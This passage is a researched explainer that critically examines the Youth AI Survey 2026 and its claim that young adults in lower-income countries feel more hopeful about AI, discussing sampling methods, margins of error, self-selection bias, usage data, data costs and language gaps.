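# The Youth AI Survey 2026 and whether young adults in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI

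## What the survey is and what its authors claimed

The Youth AI Survey 2026 is a questionnaire on how people aged 18 to 35 use artificial intelligence (AI), what keeps them from using it, and their hopes and fears about it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge in the UK and Makerere University in Uganda ran it with Restless Development, an international charity that works with young people. They gathered 1,864 responses between 4 and 22 March 2026. The largest numbers came from eight African countries, India, Nepal and the UK, according to Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July, three of the researchers said that, based on the results, young adults in poorer countries seem more hopeful about AI than those in the West.

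### The claim and its wording

Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini published an article on 7 July 2026 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They open by writing that young people in low- and middle-income countries "appear generally more optimistic" than their Western peers about how AI "can enhance their work prospects and social lives". Other outlets republished the article, including allAfrica, as *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026), and the South African technology site Stuff.

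This wording is cautious, since "appear" and "generally" both leave room for exceptions. The sentence also covers only optimism about work prospects and social lives, not feelings about AI as a whole. Someone can expect a chatbot to help with a job application and still think that AI companies have too much power. "Can enhance" refers to what AI might do for people, and it is easier to be optimistic about that than about what AI has done for them so far. The article's headline, that young adults in lower-income countries "feel more positive" about AI's potential, omits both "appear" and "generally".

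Barford and her colleagues mention social lives in their opening sentence, but their text gives no figures for them, as it does for work and education. The opening sentence leaves out education, where they report the most widespread hope.

Anyone who accepts the claim is accepting three things at once:

1. The people who answered are hopeful about what AI can do for their work and social lives.
2. Those people are similar enough to other young people in their countries to stand for them.
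3. Young people in the West are less hopeful about the same things.

Each of these claims could be false even if the other two are true. The answers show whether the respondents are hopeful. Whether they represent anyone else depends on how they came to take part. Comparing them with the West requires Western answers, ideally to the same questions from people of the same age. The survey includes some answers from the UK for comparison, but the UK is only one Western country. For the wider contrast, Barford and her colleagues link the words "western peers" in the allAfrica copy to a Time magazine article on teenagers and AI risk. Most teenagers are too young for a survey that starts at 18, so the article can't support much of the comparison.

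### Who ran it, who paid and why

Barford, a research professor in Cambridge's Language Technology Lab, trained as a geographer and had earlier studied living wages, informal work and young people's livelihoods in Uganda, Nepal and Indonesia. Occhini is a postdoctoral researcher in the same lab, and Mugeere heads the Department of Sociology and Anthropology at Makerere. Staff of all three organisations, including the charity, designed the questionnaire, ran it and analysed the answers.

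The two universities and the charity published the full results as *Work, study and leisure in the age of Artificial intelligence* (2026). Cambridge's repository lists two funders. One is the International Science Partnerships Fund, which the UK government's *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)* describes as its flagship fund for international science, with up to £611 million to spend over the four years from 2026–27. The repository names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the fund's manager. According to the British Council's *International Science Partnerships Fund*, that department is now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

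The other source is EQUATE, short for "Towards Globally Equitable Language Technologies", a Cambridge project led by the computational linguist Anna Korhonen. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Anna Korhonen awarded ERC Advanced Grant* describes it as a five-year, €2.5 million project to make language technology fairer across the world's languages. The European Research Council chose the project, and UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body, pays for it. No AI company is listed as a funder. A Google policy manager spoke at the launch event, but this was four months after the last response came in.

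The researchers were interested in poorer countries before the survey. *AI for Global Development*, a programme page from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), features EQUATE and a youth employment programme that Barford helped to found. Occhini led a study of how language AI spreads, and CHIA (2026) summarised its main result in February, which was that resources accumulate around a small group of "winner" languages. People with this background are probably more likely to notice exclusion than enthusiasm, so they do not seem to have been hoping to find optimism. This is only mildly reassuring, since a survey can mislead even if nobody intends it to.

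Barford and her colleagues say they did the survey because there had been little evidence of how young people in low- and middle-income countries use AI or how they feel about it. They link this gap to the preliminary report of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, published just before their article, and to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's remark that the world cannot govern what it does not understand.

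The claim of "little evidence" is fair if read narrowly, but other surveys have also asked young people about AI. *Time to Act*, a report from Generation Unlimited, a youth partnership that UNICEF hosts, draws on a survey about work and generative AI (the kind that produces text and images). That survey reached 53,878 young people in 184 countries, nearly 29 times as many people as the Youth AI Survey. UNICEF (2026) has published results from nationally representative household surveys in ten countries, with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each, and found that between 18% and 50% of children had ever used AI. The Youth AI Survey adds a single set of questions about use, barriers, hopes and worries, put to adults under 36 in several African countries where such data are scarce.

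The article came out two weeks before the formal launch, a webinar on 21 July 2026. Of the 366 people who registered, 134 attended, according to Restless Development's *Youth AI Survey 2026 Launch Webinar Event Overview* (2026). At the webinar, the partners said they would look into a second wave with more countries and more questions.

### Ten countries, or more than 65

The article and the charity's own account differ on where the answers came from. Barford, Mugeere and Occhini describe a survey of people in ten countries (Angola, India, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe), with the UK added for comparison, and give the total as 1,864. Restless Development gives the same total but says the respondents came from more than 65 countries, and calls the ten and the UK the "top eleven" among them. The charity repeated the figure of more than 65 at the launch.

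The most likely explanation is that the article simplified the sample for general readers, naming only the eleven countries with enough responses to discuss individually but giving the total from a questionnaire open to young people anywhere. If so, the 1,864 respondents include people from at least 55 other countries, some perhaps with a single respondent each. The ten countries would then account for fewer than 1,864 respondents, because the total also includes people from Britain and the other countries.

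When Barford and her colleagues give a percentage of "our participants", the group may well include people in the UK and other rich countries. A percentage of "those from lower-income countries" should exclude them, so only figures of that kind, or figures for a single country, bear directly on the claim.

### Which countries count as lower-income

"Low-income" and "middle-income" are World Bank categories. Every 1 July the Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, which is the total income of a country's residents divided by the population. It converts this figure into US dollars using the Atlas method, which smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates, and adjusts the thresholds each year for inflation. The table shows the thresholds for the year to June 2026, when the fieldwork took place, and where the eleven countries fall.

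| World Bank group | Income per person in 2024 | Countries in the survey's top eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,135 or less | Sierra Leone, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,136 to $4,495 | Angola, India, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| Upper-middle | $4,496 to $13,935 | none |
| High | more than $13,935 | United Kingdom |

Each country's group comes from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a list that the American accreditor of pharmacy schools keeps for its own purposes. These groups still hold after the latest update, which applies through June 2027. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), only six countries changed group in that update: Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Togo and Viet Nam.

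The empty row is a problem for the claim as worded. "Low- and middle-income countries" includes upper-middle-income countries such as China, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. None of the ten countries is in that group, and eight of them are in sub-Saharan Africa. Even if the survey were otherwise perfect, its country results would describe only the poorer part of the range that the opening sentence covers.

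The comparison with "Western" peers is similarly loose, because "Western" is not an income group. Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are all high-income countries, but the views of young people there don't affect whether the claim about Western peers is true. Comparing poorer countries with the West is different from comparing them with richer countries, although the two are easy to confuse.

### Samples and margins of error

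Whether 1,864 people can represent millions depends mostly on how they got into the survey. In a probability sample, researchers choose respondents at random from a list or other source that covers nearly the whole population. Each person has a known chance of selection, which is never zero. *Methods 101* (2018), from the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, describes telephone polls that start from such a sample as the gold standard of past decades. Random selection is the main reason 1,000 people can represent 250 million. The other reason is weighting. If too few respondents left school early, for example, the pollster counts the answers of those who did a little more heavily.

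The Youth AI Survey used an opt-in sample: people saw an invitation and decided whether to take part, so nobody knows what chance any given person had of being included. The invitation, Restless Development's *The Youth AI Survey*, asked readers aged 18 to 35 whether they thought AI was taking over the world and whether they were worried about its future. It offered a chance to win a £100 voucher for filling in a form that took 10 to 15 minutes and was available in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

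The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could move a percentage from a random sample. Pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence, which means that about five times in 100 the true figure will lie outside it. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* give some answer, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Pollsters normally quote the result for *p* equal to one half, where it is largest. With 1,864 people, that is 2.3 percentage points. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. For example, 40% is 10 percentage points higher than 30%, but it is also a third higher, so writers can make the same difference look small or large by switching between the two measures.

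Smaller groups have much wider margins of error. If all 1,864 responses had come from the eleven main countries in equal numbers, each country would have 169 responses and a margin of 7.5 points. The margin for the difference between two such countries would be nearly 11 points. A modest gap between, say, Kenya and the UK could then be due to chance, even in a perfectly random survey.

This survey did not use a random sample, so strictly none of these margins applies to it. According to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association, the measure applies only to probability samples, not to opt-in online surveys. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) is slightly more permissive. It allows pollsters to calculate a margin for an opt-in sample, but only by relying on modelling assumptions instead of the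 mathematics of random draws. The pollster Gary Langer took the stricter line at the association's conference in May 2026. His *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) quotes the association's earlier guidance that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample is "misleading". Barford and her colleagues give no margin of error for the figures in their article, and neither does the charity in its summary, which is correct by the association's standard.

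The rule exists because chance is usually a smaller problem than self-selection in an opt-in survey. Suppose people who already like AI are twice as likely to click on an invitation to a survey about it. Doubling the number of responses would halve the variance due to chance, but enthusiasts would be just as overrepresented. An invitation that appealed mainly to worried people would bias the result the other way, and a larger sample would not fix that either.

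## Who answered, and whom they can speak for

Most people who answered the Youth AI Survey lived in towns or cities, and most had finished high school or university, according to Restless Development. This makes them unusual in some of the ten countries. They also use AI far more than outside data suggests. Their answers probably represent connected, educated young adults better than others their age.

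### How people came to take part

Restless Development invited people to fill in an online questionnaire through the website of its Youth Collective, a network of young people and youth organisations. The invitation page also had a link for readers who had not yet joined the network. Anyone who found the page could open the questionnaire, but people already in touch with the charity were the most likely to find it.

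It is unclear whether anyone answered in person. In the article that Stuff republished, Barford and her colleagues mention that many people rely on basic phones. A 15-minute web form is hard to fill in on a basic phone, so some respondents may have borrowed a device or had help from a volunteer.

The article, the charity's summary and the Cambridge repository's record for *Work, study and leisure in the age of Artificial intelligence* do not report the number of responses from each country, the split between online and in-person answers, or any weighting. Without the country counts and weights, it is safest to assume that each published percentage is an unweighted share of the people who replied.

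The choice of languages further limited who could answer. Portuguese suits Angola, and many educated people in the other nine countries read English, but there was no version in Swahili, Hindi or Nepali. Restless Development's earlier survey, *The Youth Collective Survey 2022* (2022), was available in Hindi and Arabic. People who read only a local language may also benefit least from AI tools, so leaving them out could make the remaining answers more hopeful.

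The prize, a £100 voucher, is worth more than a tenth of a year's average income in a country at the World Bank's low-income threshold, but only a tiny fraction in the UK. The draw may therefore have attracted people in Uganda who had little interest in AI, while in the UK it probably mattered less than curiosity about the topic. This could have made the African samples more typical of young people there, but nobody can tell how large the effect was.

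The respondents are more unusual in some countries than in others. Afrobarometer, a research network that has surveyed Africans since 1999, reports on the same age group, 18 to 35. In Tanzania, 33% of them have secondary education and another 8% have gone further (*Tanzanian youth better educated than older generations but struggle with unemployment*, 2025). In Zambia, the two groups together make up 71% (*Zambian youth prioritise management of the economy*, 2024). These figures may include people who left secondary school early, so the share who finished may be lower. A group in which most people completed high school can't be typical of young Tanzanians, though it might be fairly typical of young Zambians. Comparing the two countries' answers then partly means comparing different parts of society.

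Poverty probably also kept some people from taking part. Two-thirds of young Ugandans had experienced moderate or high "lived poverty" in the previous year, according to Afrobarometer's *Majority of youth see Uganda as moving in right direction*. Lived poverty is a measure of how often people go without basics such as food, clean water and medical care. Someone in that position is unlikely to spend mobile data on a questionnaire about AI.

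### Other ways to survey young people

The researchers could have chosen a more representative method, but every alternative costs more, and each one misses somebody.

The most thorough option is to send interviewers to randomly chosen homes. Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* and an account in The Continent (2023), a pan-African newspaper, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

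1. Afrobarometer divides the country by region and by urban or rural location, and gives each part a share of the interviews that matches its share of the population.
2. It draws small census areas at random, with populous areas more likely to come up.
3. In each area the team picks a random starting point. Interviewers walk off in different directions, counting households, and stop at the fifth and the tenth.
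4. At each household the interviewer lists the adults and picks one at random, alternating between men and women from one household to the next. Nobody else may stand in, so a husband can't answer for his wife.

The last rule matters because without it, interviewers would mostly talk to whoever was at home and willing, which is self-selection again on a smaller scale.

Interviewers usually train for five days, then travel in teams of four with a supervisor, and each interview lasts about an hour in a language the respondent chooses, according to Afrobarometer's *Surveys and methods*. The teams do eight interviews in each area because travelling to eight areas for one interview each would cost drastically more, according to Afrobarometer's *Weights Protocol* (2022). A standard sample of 1,200 people therefore means visiting 150 areas.

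Clustering interviews like this has a statistical price. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so eight people in one village tell a pollster less than eight people from all over the country. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of interviews per area and *r* measures how alike neighbours' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Afrobarometer's stated margin for 1,200 people, 2.8 points, is what the formula for a simple random sample gives, with no allowance for clustering. If *r* were 0.05, the variance would rise by 35% and the margin to about 3.3 points. That is a modest loss, and pollsters can estimate it.

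Because the interviewers know each person's chance of selection, Afrobarometer can also correct for unequal chances. Someone who had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts twice as much as someone who had a 1 in 5,000 chance. A survey can't make this correction for people who clicked on a link, because their chances are unknown. Afrobarometer also gives each national sample equal weight when it combines countries. Unless the Youth AI Survey did something similar, a percentage of all participants could mostly reflect the two or three countries with the most responses.

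*Ugandans prioritise job creation and education to help young people* (Muhammad, 2026) reports on a survey that used this method to interview 3,000 adults face to face in January 2025, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The sample was 61% larger than that of the Youth AI Survey, which covered more than 65 countries, but not everyone in it was young. If half of a standard Afrobarometer sample of 1,200 were aged 18 to 35, the margin of error for that group would be 4 percentage points before allowing for clustering.

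Even Afrobarometer normally leaves out people in institutions, including students who live in dormitories. Those students are probably among the heaviest users of AI in these countries. A household survey could therefore understate young people's AI use a little, while an online invitation overstates it, perhaps by a lot.

PSB Insights' *African Youth Survey* (2026) used a cheaper form of face-to-face interviewing. In each country, interviewers spoke to about 300 people aged 18 to 24, half of them women, in three locations with five districts in each. They worked in local languages and offered no reward. This method reaches people who are offline, but it excludes anyone living outside the three locations, and the upper age limit of 24 is well below 35.

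Telephone surveys avoid the travel. A pollster can dial random numbers, as Afrobarometer did in Namibia in 2020, or call back people it has already interviewed at home. Afrobarometer's interviewers have collected phone numbers from consenting respondents for later surveys since October 2020, according to its *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2025). Both approaches miss people without a phone, and someone with two numbers is twice as likely to get a random call as someone with one.

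An online panel is a list of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. The company that runs it invites members until it has filled quotas, such as a certain number of women under 25 or of people outside the capital. Quotas make a sample look like the population in the ways the company chose. They can't add people who are offline, and they don't guarantee that the young women who join panels think like those who don't.

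| Method | Main costs | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interviews at random homes | Training, travel, about an hour per interview | Students in dormitories, people in conflict areas |
| Phone calls to random or known numbers | Call centre staff, airtime, many unanswered calls | People without a phone or a signal |
| Online panel with quotas | A fee for each completed answer | People who are offline or never join panels |
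| Open invitation through a charity | Staff time and a small prize | People who are offline, outside the charity's reach or unable to read the languages on offer |

Researchers do not have to use the same method in every country. The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-country surveys recommend letting each country adapt its sample design, as long as every stage of selection uses known probabilities. The Pew Research Center did roughly this in its 2025 survey on AI, interviewing people by telephone in countries such as France and Japan and face to face in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

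An open invitation is still useful because it is quick, can reach dozens of countries at once, and collects comments that can raise problems a pollster would not have thought to ask about. For a report on the UK government's website, the research company Savanta used panel surveys as the main evidence and an open consultation as the secondary source. It called the panel surveys statistically representative, which is too strong because people choose to join panels too, but ranking the sources this way is sensible. Comparing them increases confidence where they agree and shows how the most motivated people differ from the rest where they don't.

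### What chance alone could do

Even if the Youth AI Survey had used a random sample, an average of 169 responses in each of the eleven main countries would have meant a margin of error of 7.5 points. The true average must be lower, because some responses came from other countries. If 55 other countries supplied five people each, the main eleven would average about 144 responses, with a margin of 8.2 points. Countries below the average would have wider margins, such as 12.7 points for a country with 60 responses.

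Results for young women or young men in one country are even less precise. Half of 169 is about 85 people, which gives a margin of error of 10.6 points. The margin for the difference between two such groups is √2 times as large, or 15 points. So if 60% of young women and 50% of young men in one country said they were hopeful, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Pooling the ten countries would shrink these margins considerably, so chance is a serious concern for the country results but less so for the overall figures. Pooling would not correct for self-selection, however. According to a South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) toolkit on consulting citizens, how people are selected matters much more than how many are selected.

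### What selection could do

An invented example shows how large the other kind of error can get. Suppose 80% of young people with a good internet connection are hopeful about AI, compared with 50% of those without one. Suppose also that 35% of the country's young people have a good connection, but 90% of the survey's respondents do.

| | Connected | Unconnected | Share who are hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
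| Survey sample | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 50% = 77% |
| Whole population | 35% | 65% | 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 50% = 60.5% |

Every respondent has answered honestly, yet the survey is wrong by 16.5 points. The error is the product of two gaps:

(0.90 − 0.35) × (80 − 50) = 16.5 points

This error does not depend on the number of respondents. With 1,864 people, the usual formula would give a margin of about 1.9 points around 77%, so a pollster who relied on it would report a range of 75% to 79%, far from the true figure. The error would disappear if either gap were zero. For example, a sample full of connected people would not bias the result if connected and unconnected people felt the same way.

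In principle, weighting could correct the result. A pollster who knew that only 35% of young people were connected could count each unconnected respondent 6.5 times and each connected one about 0.4 times, which would bring the estimate back to 60.5%. But in a country sample of 169, 17 people would then account for 65% of the weighted total. The margin of error would grow to nearly 16 points, even if those 17 were a random draw from all unconnected young people. They wouldn't be, because unconnected people who manage to fill in an online form are not typical. If the sample included no unconnected people, weighting could not make up for their absence.

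The survey could also understate hope. If the two levels of hope were swapped, so that 50% of connected and 80% of unconnected people were hopeful, it would show 53% when the true figure was 69.5%. But Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that people with less education were generally more likely than people with more education to be more concerned than excited about AI. It also found that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. Both findings suggest that a sample of educated, connected people will look too hopeful, so selection probably inflates the survey's result on optimism. The sample may also look too worried, since the Youth AI Survey's daily users were its most concerned respondents.

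### Checking the sample against outside data

Even without knowing how a survey recruited its respondents, we can judge how selective the sample is by comparing it with better samples on something other than the opinion being studied. AI use is the obvious choice. In the Youth AI Survey, 64.4% of respondents said they use AI every day, a figure from the launch event that Restless Development hosted.

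UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* draws on the household surveys in which 18% to 50% of internet users aged 12 to 17 had ever used AI, depending on the country. The average across the ten countries was 38%, and it was 44% among those aged 15 to 17, the closest in age to the Youth AI Survey's respondents. Only 12% of the children's parents or caregivers had used AI. In the countries with the lowest use, many children did not know what AI was.

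The comparison is inexact. UNICEF's surveys ended in early 2025, about a year before the Youth AI Survey, and AI use grew quickly in between. University students and job seekers also have more reasons to use AI than 12-year-olds do. But other differences should make UNICEF's figures higher. UNICEF surveyed a different set of countries (Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia), most of which are richer than any of the ten in the Youth AI Survey. Its figures also leave out children who are offline, and they count anyone who has ever used AI, which is much more common than using it every day. UNICEF cites a figure of 64% for American teenagers who have ever used an AI chatbot, almost exactly the share of the Youth AI Survey's respondents who use AI daily. A year's growth and a few years' difference in age seem unlikely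 to fully explain why daily use in the Youth AI Survey is so high.

Pew's data are more relevant because they include three of the ten countries: India, Kenya and Nigeria. Only 12% of adults in Kenya and 14% in India said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the US. Pew's partners interviewed people between January and April 2025, so these data too are about a year older than the Youth AI Survey. They also cover adults of all ages, and young adults nearly everywhere had heard more about AI than older adults.

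However, age can explain only part of the difference. If half of Kenya's adults are under 35, then at most 24% of that younger half could have heard a lot about AI, even if no older Kenyan had. The same calculation gives 28% for India. People can use a chatbot inside a messaging app every day without having heard much about AI, so low awareness does not rule out wide use. Still, a ceiling of about a quarter in early 2025 is hard to reconcile with daily use by most young people a year later.

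Even in South Africa, which is richer than any of the ten countries, one in three people in a survey of more than 3,000 had never heard of AI (The Conversation, *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI*, 2025).

The Youth AI Survey almost certainly has too many AI users and too few people with little experience of AI. The second group matters because its members often have no settled view. In UNICEF's surveys, 23% of children did not know or would not say whether AI worried them, and most of those children had never used it. A survey with few such people will make a country's youth look more enthusiastic and more decided about AI than they are.

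This also affects which Western group makes a fair comparison. A national poll of young Americans includes many who rarely use AI, so comparing it with the Youth AI Survey means comparing a cross-section of young people with a group of keen users. The survey's own UK respondents are a better match in one respect, since they chose to answer the same questionnaire. But nearly all young people in Britain are online, while many in Uganda or Nepal are not, so the survey probably drew on a much narrower part of the population in the poorer countries.

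## Reading the results on use and access

In the Youth AI Survey, 64.4% of respondents use AI every day, about a fifth use it weekly, and roughly 15% use it less often or not at all. Restless Development describes the non-users as people who never "knowingly" use AI. That qualification is sensible, since someone can read an AI-written summary above their search results without thinking of it as AI.

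### What respondents use AI for

Learning new skills was the most common use across countries, in both rural and urban areas. The other main use was academic work. People also used AI to look for jobs. Only 14% earn income directly from AI tools, according to the article that Stuff republished.

That is about 260 people across all countries, and "directly" makes the category narrow. It excludes an accountant who works faster with a chatbot and a graduate who gets a job with a letter that a chatbot improved. The figure therefore probably understates how much AI helps respondents economically. Still, most of those who are hopeful about AI's effect on work are making a forecast rather than describing their own earnings.

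Chat histories can help check what people say about their AI use. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and finished collecting the histories in February 2026, just before the Youth AI Survey began. An AI model classified each conversation as work, coursework or personal use. Personal use made up 61.5% of conversations in India and 55% in Nigeria. Across all four countries, work and coursework each made up about a fifth.

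This is consistent with the survey because the survey counts people who have used AI for a given purpose, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted conversations. A student who asks for help with one essay and then has nine chats about health and football counts as a learner in the survey, although 90% of her conversations are personal. Someone teaching himself to code outside any course might also be counted under personal use. So more people can use AI for learning than for any other purpose, even if most conversations are about something else.

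### Differences between countries

Respondents in Tanzania and Kenya use AI widely and for many purposes, while those in India and Angola use it less. The charity's summary gives no percentages for this. Each country had so few responses that small differences in the ranking could be due to chance.

Figures from DataReportal, which compiles statistics on internet use, also show heavy AI use among Kenyans who are online. In the past month, 97.5% of Kenyan internet users had used at least one AI tool, the highest share of 54 countries, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. Microsoft's estimate for late 2025 was much lower, at 8.1% for Kenya and 6.8% for both Uganda and Tanzania, against a world average of 16.3%, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average*.

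The figures differ partly because DataReportal's covers only internet users, while Microsoft's covers everyone aged 15 to 64. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for device market share, internet access and population. But internet access can't account for the whole gap. If 97.5% of Kenyans online used AI and only 8.1% of all working-age Kenyans did, then only about 8% of working-age Kenyans would be online, which is implausibly low. The two sources must also define AI use differently, and DataReportal's definition is probably broader.

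Microsoft's figures also look rough. Somalia, Burundi and South Sudan have the same 6.8% as Uganda and Tanzania. This suggests that Microsoft gave several countries a shared regional value, so we can't use its estimates to tell whether Tanzanians use AI more than Ugandans.

Respondents in India use AI less than those in most of the other countries, yet Restless Development found that AI's reported effect on finding work and earning income was biggest in India and Tanzania and smallest in the UK. Perhaps Indian users concentrate more on money. In the chat histories, earning and finance made up 17.7% of Indian conversations and only 3.3% of Nigerian ones. Participants in both countries came from the same gig-work site, so recruitment doesn't obviously explain the difference, although 77% of the Indian participants were men, compared with 53% of the Nigerians.

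### Men and women

More men than women said they had "a lot" of AI knowledge (38% against 23%). Men were also almost twice as likely to use AI to look for work (33% against 17%). Women used it more than men for social media and healthcare information, while men used it more for other purposes.

The gaps between men and women in knowledge and job search, 15 and 16 points, are too wide to be due to chance. If the sample were random and half the respondents were women, the margin of error for each gap would be about 4 points. But the survey's open invitation could have attracted different kinds of men and women, such as male programmers and female students.

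Barford and her colleagues think the knowledge gap probably reflects both confidence, which starts to differ between boys and girls at school age, and different levels of AI use. The survey data can test the part about use, by comparing men and women who use AI equally often. The amount of the gap that daily use could explain is

(men's daily-use rate − women's daily-use rate) × (share of daily users claiming a lot of knowledge − share of other users claiming it)

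If daily users were 30 points more likely than others to claim a lot of knowledge, use could explain the whole gap in claimed knowledge between men and women only if men were 50 points more likely to use AI daily, for example 89% against 39%. No published result suggests a difference that large, so use is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Confidence is harder to test because respondents rated their own knowledge. A woman who knows as much as a man but rates herself lower gives the same answer as a woman who knows less. The researchers would need a short quiz to tell the two apart.

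The researchers suggest that fewer women used AI in job searches because women have less access to data and technology and do more care work. A simpler possibility is that fewer women in the sample were looking for a job. If 60% of men and 31% of women were looking, and 55% of the job seekers in each group used AI, then 33% of all men and 17% of all women would have used it to look for work, even though male and female job seekers were equally likely to use it. Care work might explain why fewer women were looking, but in that case cheaper data would do little to close the gap. The article describes the people it quotes as self-employed, students or homemakers, so the researchers evidently recorded occupation and could at least roughly compare men and women without jobs.

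In the chat histories from Nigeria and Brazil, health and career topics tended to take up more of women's conversations than men's. This is some reason not to assume that women with access to AI are less interested in using it for their careers. The evidence is weak, though, because the differences were not statistically significant after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella corrected for making many comparisons at once.

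### The missing ChatGPT

The strangest result is the ranking of tools. Barford and her colleagues name Meta AI as the most common tool, followed by Claude, an assistant from the American company Anthropic. Their text does not mention ChatGPT. Neither the article nor the charity's summary gives the wording of the question or the list of tools respondents could choose from.

Other data make it very hard to believe that ChatGPT came third or lower. In 2025, 42.1% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used it in the past month, the highest share in the world, according to The Citizen's *Kenya ranked the world's top user of ChatGPT*. Nigeria was in the top 20. Tech Digest reports worldwide market shares for May 2026 from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports on a Pew survey of American teenagers that covered ChatGPT and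 other tools.

| Assistant | Share of world market, May 2026 (Tech Digest) | US teenagers who had ever used it (Engadget) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 59% |
| Google Gemini | 27.7% | 23% |
| Claude | 10.3% | 3% |
| Meta AI | under 5% | 20% |

A high position for Meta AI is believable. Meta has built the assistant into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, and market data may miss people who use it there. Some people could also be using it because of their data packages. Some mobile operators sell cheap bundles that work only on social media, which give access to a chatbot inside a social app but not to one on a separate website. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of chatbots and menstrual health in Pakistan, reports that government colleges there had no Wi-Fi and that a participant with only a social data package turned to My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. The same could easily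 happen with WhatsApp in Uganda or Zambia.

None of this explains why Claude, which is not built into a popular messaging app, came second. Its use did jump in the month of the fieldwork. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) refers to a "March spike" for Claude during a "QuitGPT" wave. Statcounter measures how many visits chatbots send to other websites, and ChatGPT still accounted for 76.85% of those visits in April. Claude's share in February was 1.18%, according to Statcounter figures that the data graphics site Voronoi used in a post about Africa, so even a large jump would leave it far behind ChatGPT.

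The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT was not among the options, or that the researchers asked about it separately and the article left it out. Until they publish the question next to the result, the survey is not good evidence that Claude is more popular than ChatGPT in these countries. The figure for daily use may be unaffected, since it could come from a separate question.

### What keeps people from using AI

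In every African country surveyed except Nigeria, more than half of respondents said that high data costs limit their access to AI. Respondents also mentioned weak connections and a lack of digital skills, and many rely on basic phones.

A standard target in internet policy is that a basic amount of mobile data should cost no more than 2% of average monthly income. The table applies this target to the World Bank's income thresholds and adds an invented price of $5 for a month's data.

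| Yearly income per person | Monthly income | 2% of monthly income | $5 as a share of monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,135 (top of the low-income group) | $95 | $1.89 | 5.3% |
| $4,495 (top of the lower-middle group) | $375 | $7.49 | 1.3% |
| $13,935 (top of the upper-middle group) | $1,161 | $23.23 | 0.4% |

The same $5 takes up more than 12 times as large a share of average income in the top row as in the bottom row. The share is also larger for people who live on less than their national average. For example, a student who lives on half the average income in a country at the low-income threshold would spend more than 10% of their income on this package.

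Most respondents can use AI every day even though data is expensive, partly because text uses so little of it. A 1,000-word answer in English takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a gigabyte would hold the text of more than 150,000 such answers. Loading the app or website uses far more data than the text does, and images and video use more still, but someone who already pays for data to send messages can add some chatbot use at little extra cost. High prices limit what these users do with AI, and for how long, without cutting them off completely. The online form missed people who are cut off, so the survey probably understates how much cost matters in the wider population.

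In the UK, cost matters less and respondents more often cite ethics as a reason to limit their use of AI. This makes use a risky measure of enthusiasm, since young people in the UK who avoid AI may have rejected it, while those in Uganda may want to use it but be unable to afford it. The survey may also undercount ethical objections in Uganda, because people have less reason to think about whether they should use something they can't easily get.

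### Why AI tools struggle with Shona and Luganda

Even respondents with a good connection may find that AI tools handle their language badly. A student in Zimbabwe complained that companies feed these tools the world's major languages but not Shona, which about 14 million people speak. A Ugandan respondent said that AI "barely knows the spellings, grammar and how to interpret sentences" in Luganda.

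Language models learn by predicting words in large collections of text, so they make more mistakes in languages with little text online. The grammar of Shona and Luganda adds to the problem. In these Bantu languages, a single word often expresses what takes several words in English, so many word forms are rare even in a large collection.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly developers divide their efforts between languages. It shares a co-author, Barford, with the survey, so it is not an independent check on the survey team's work, but it uses completely different data. The researchers counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, using archived copies from each December between 2020 and 2025.

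They ranked the languages by number of models and found that the numbers roughly follow a power law:

number of models = *C* / *k*^α

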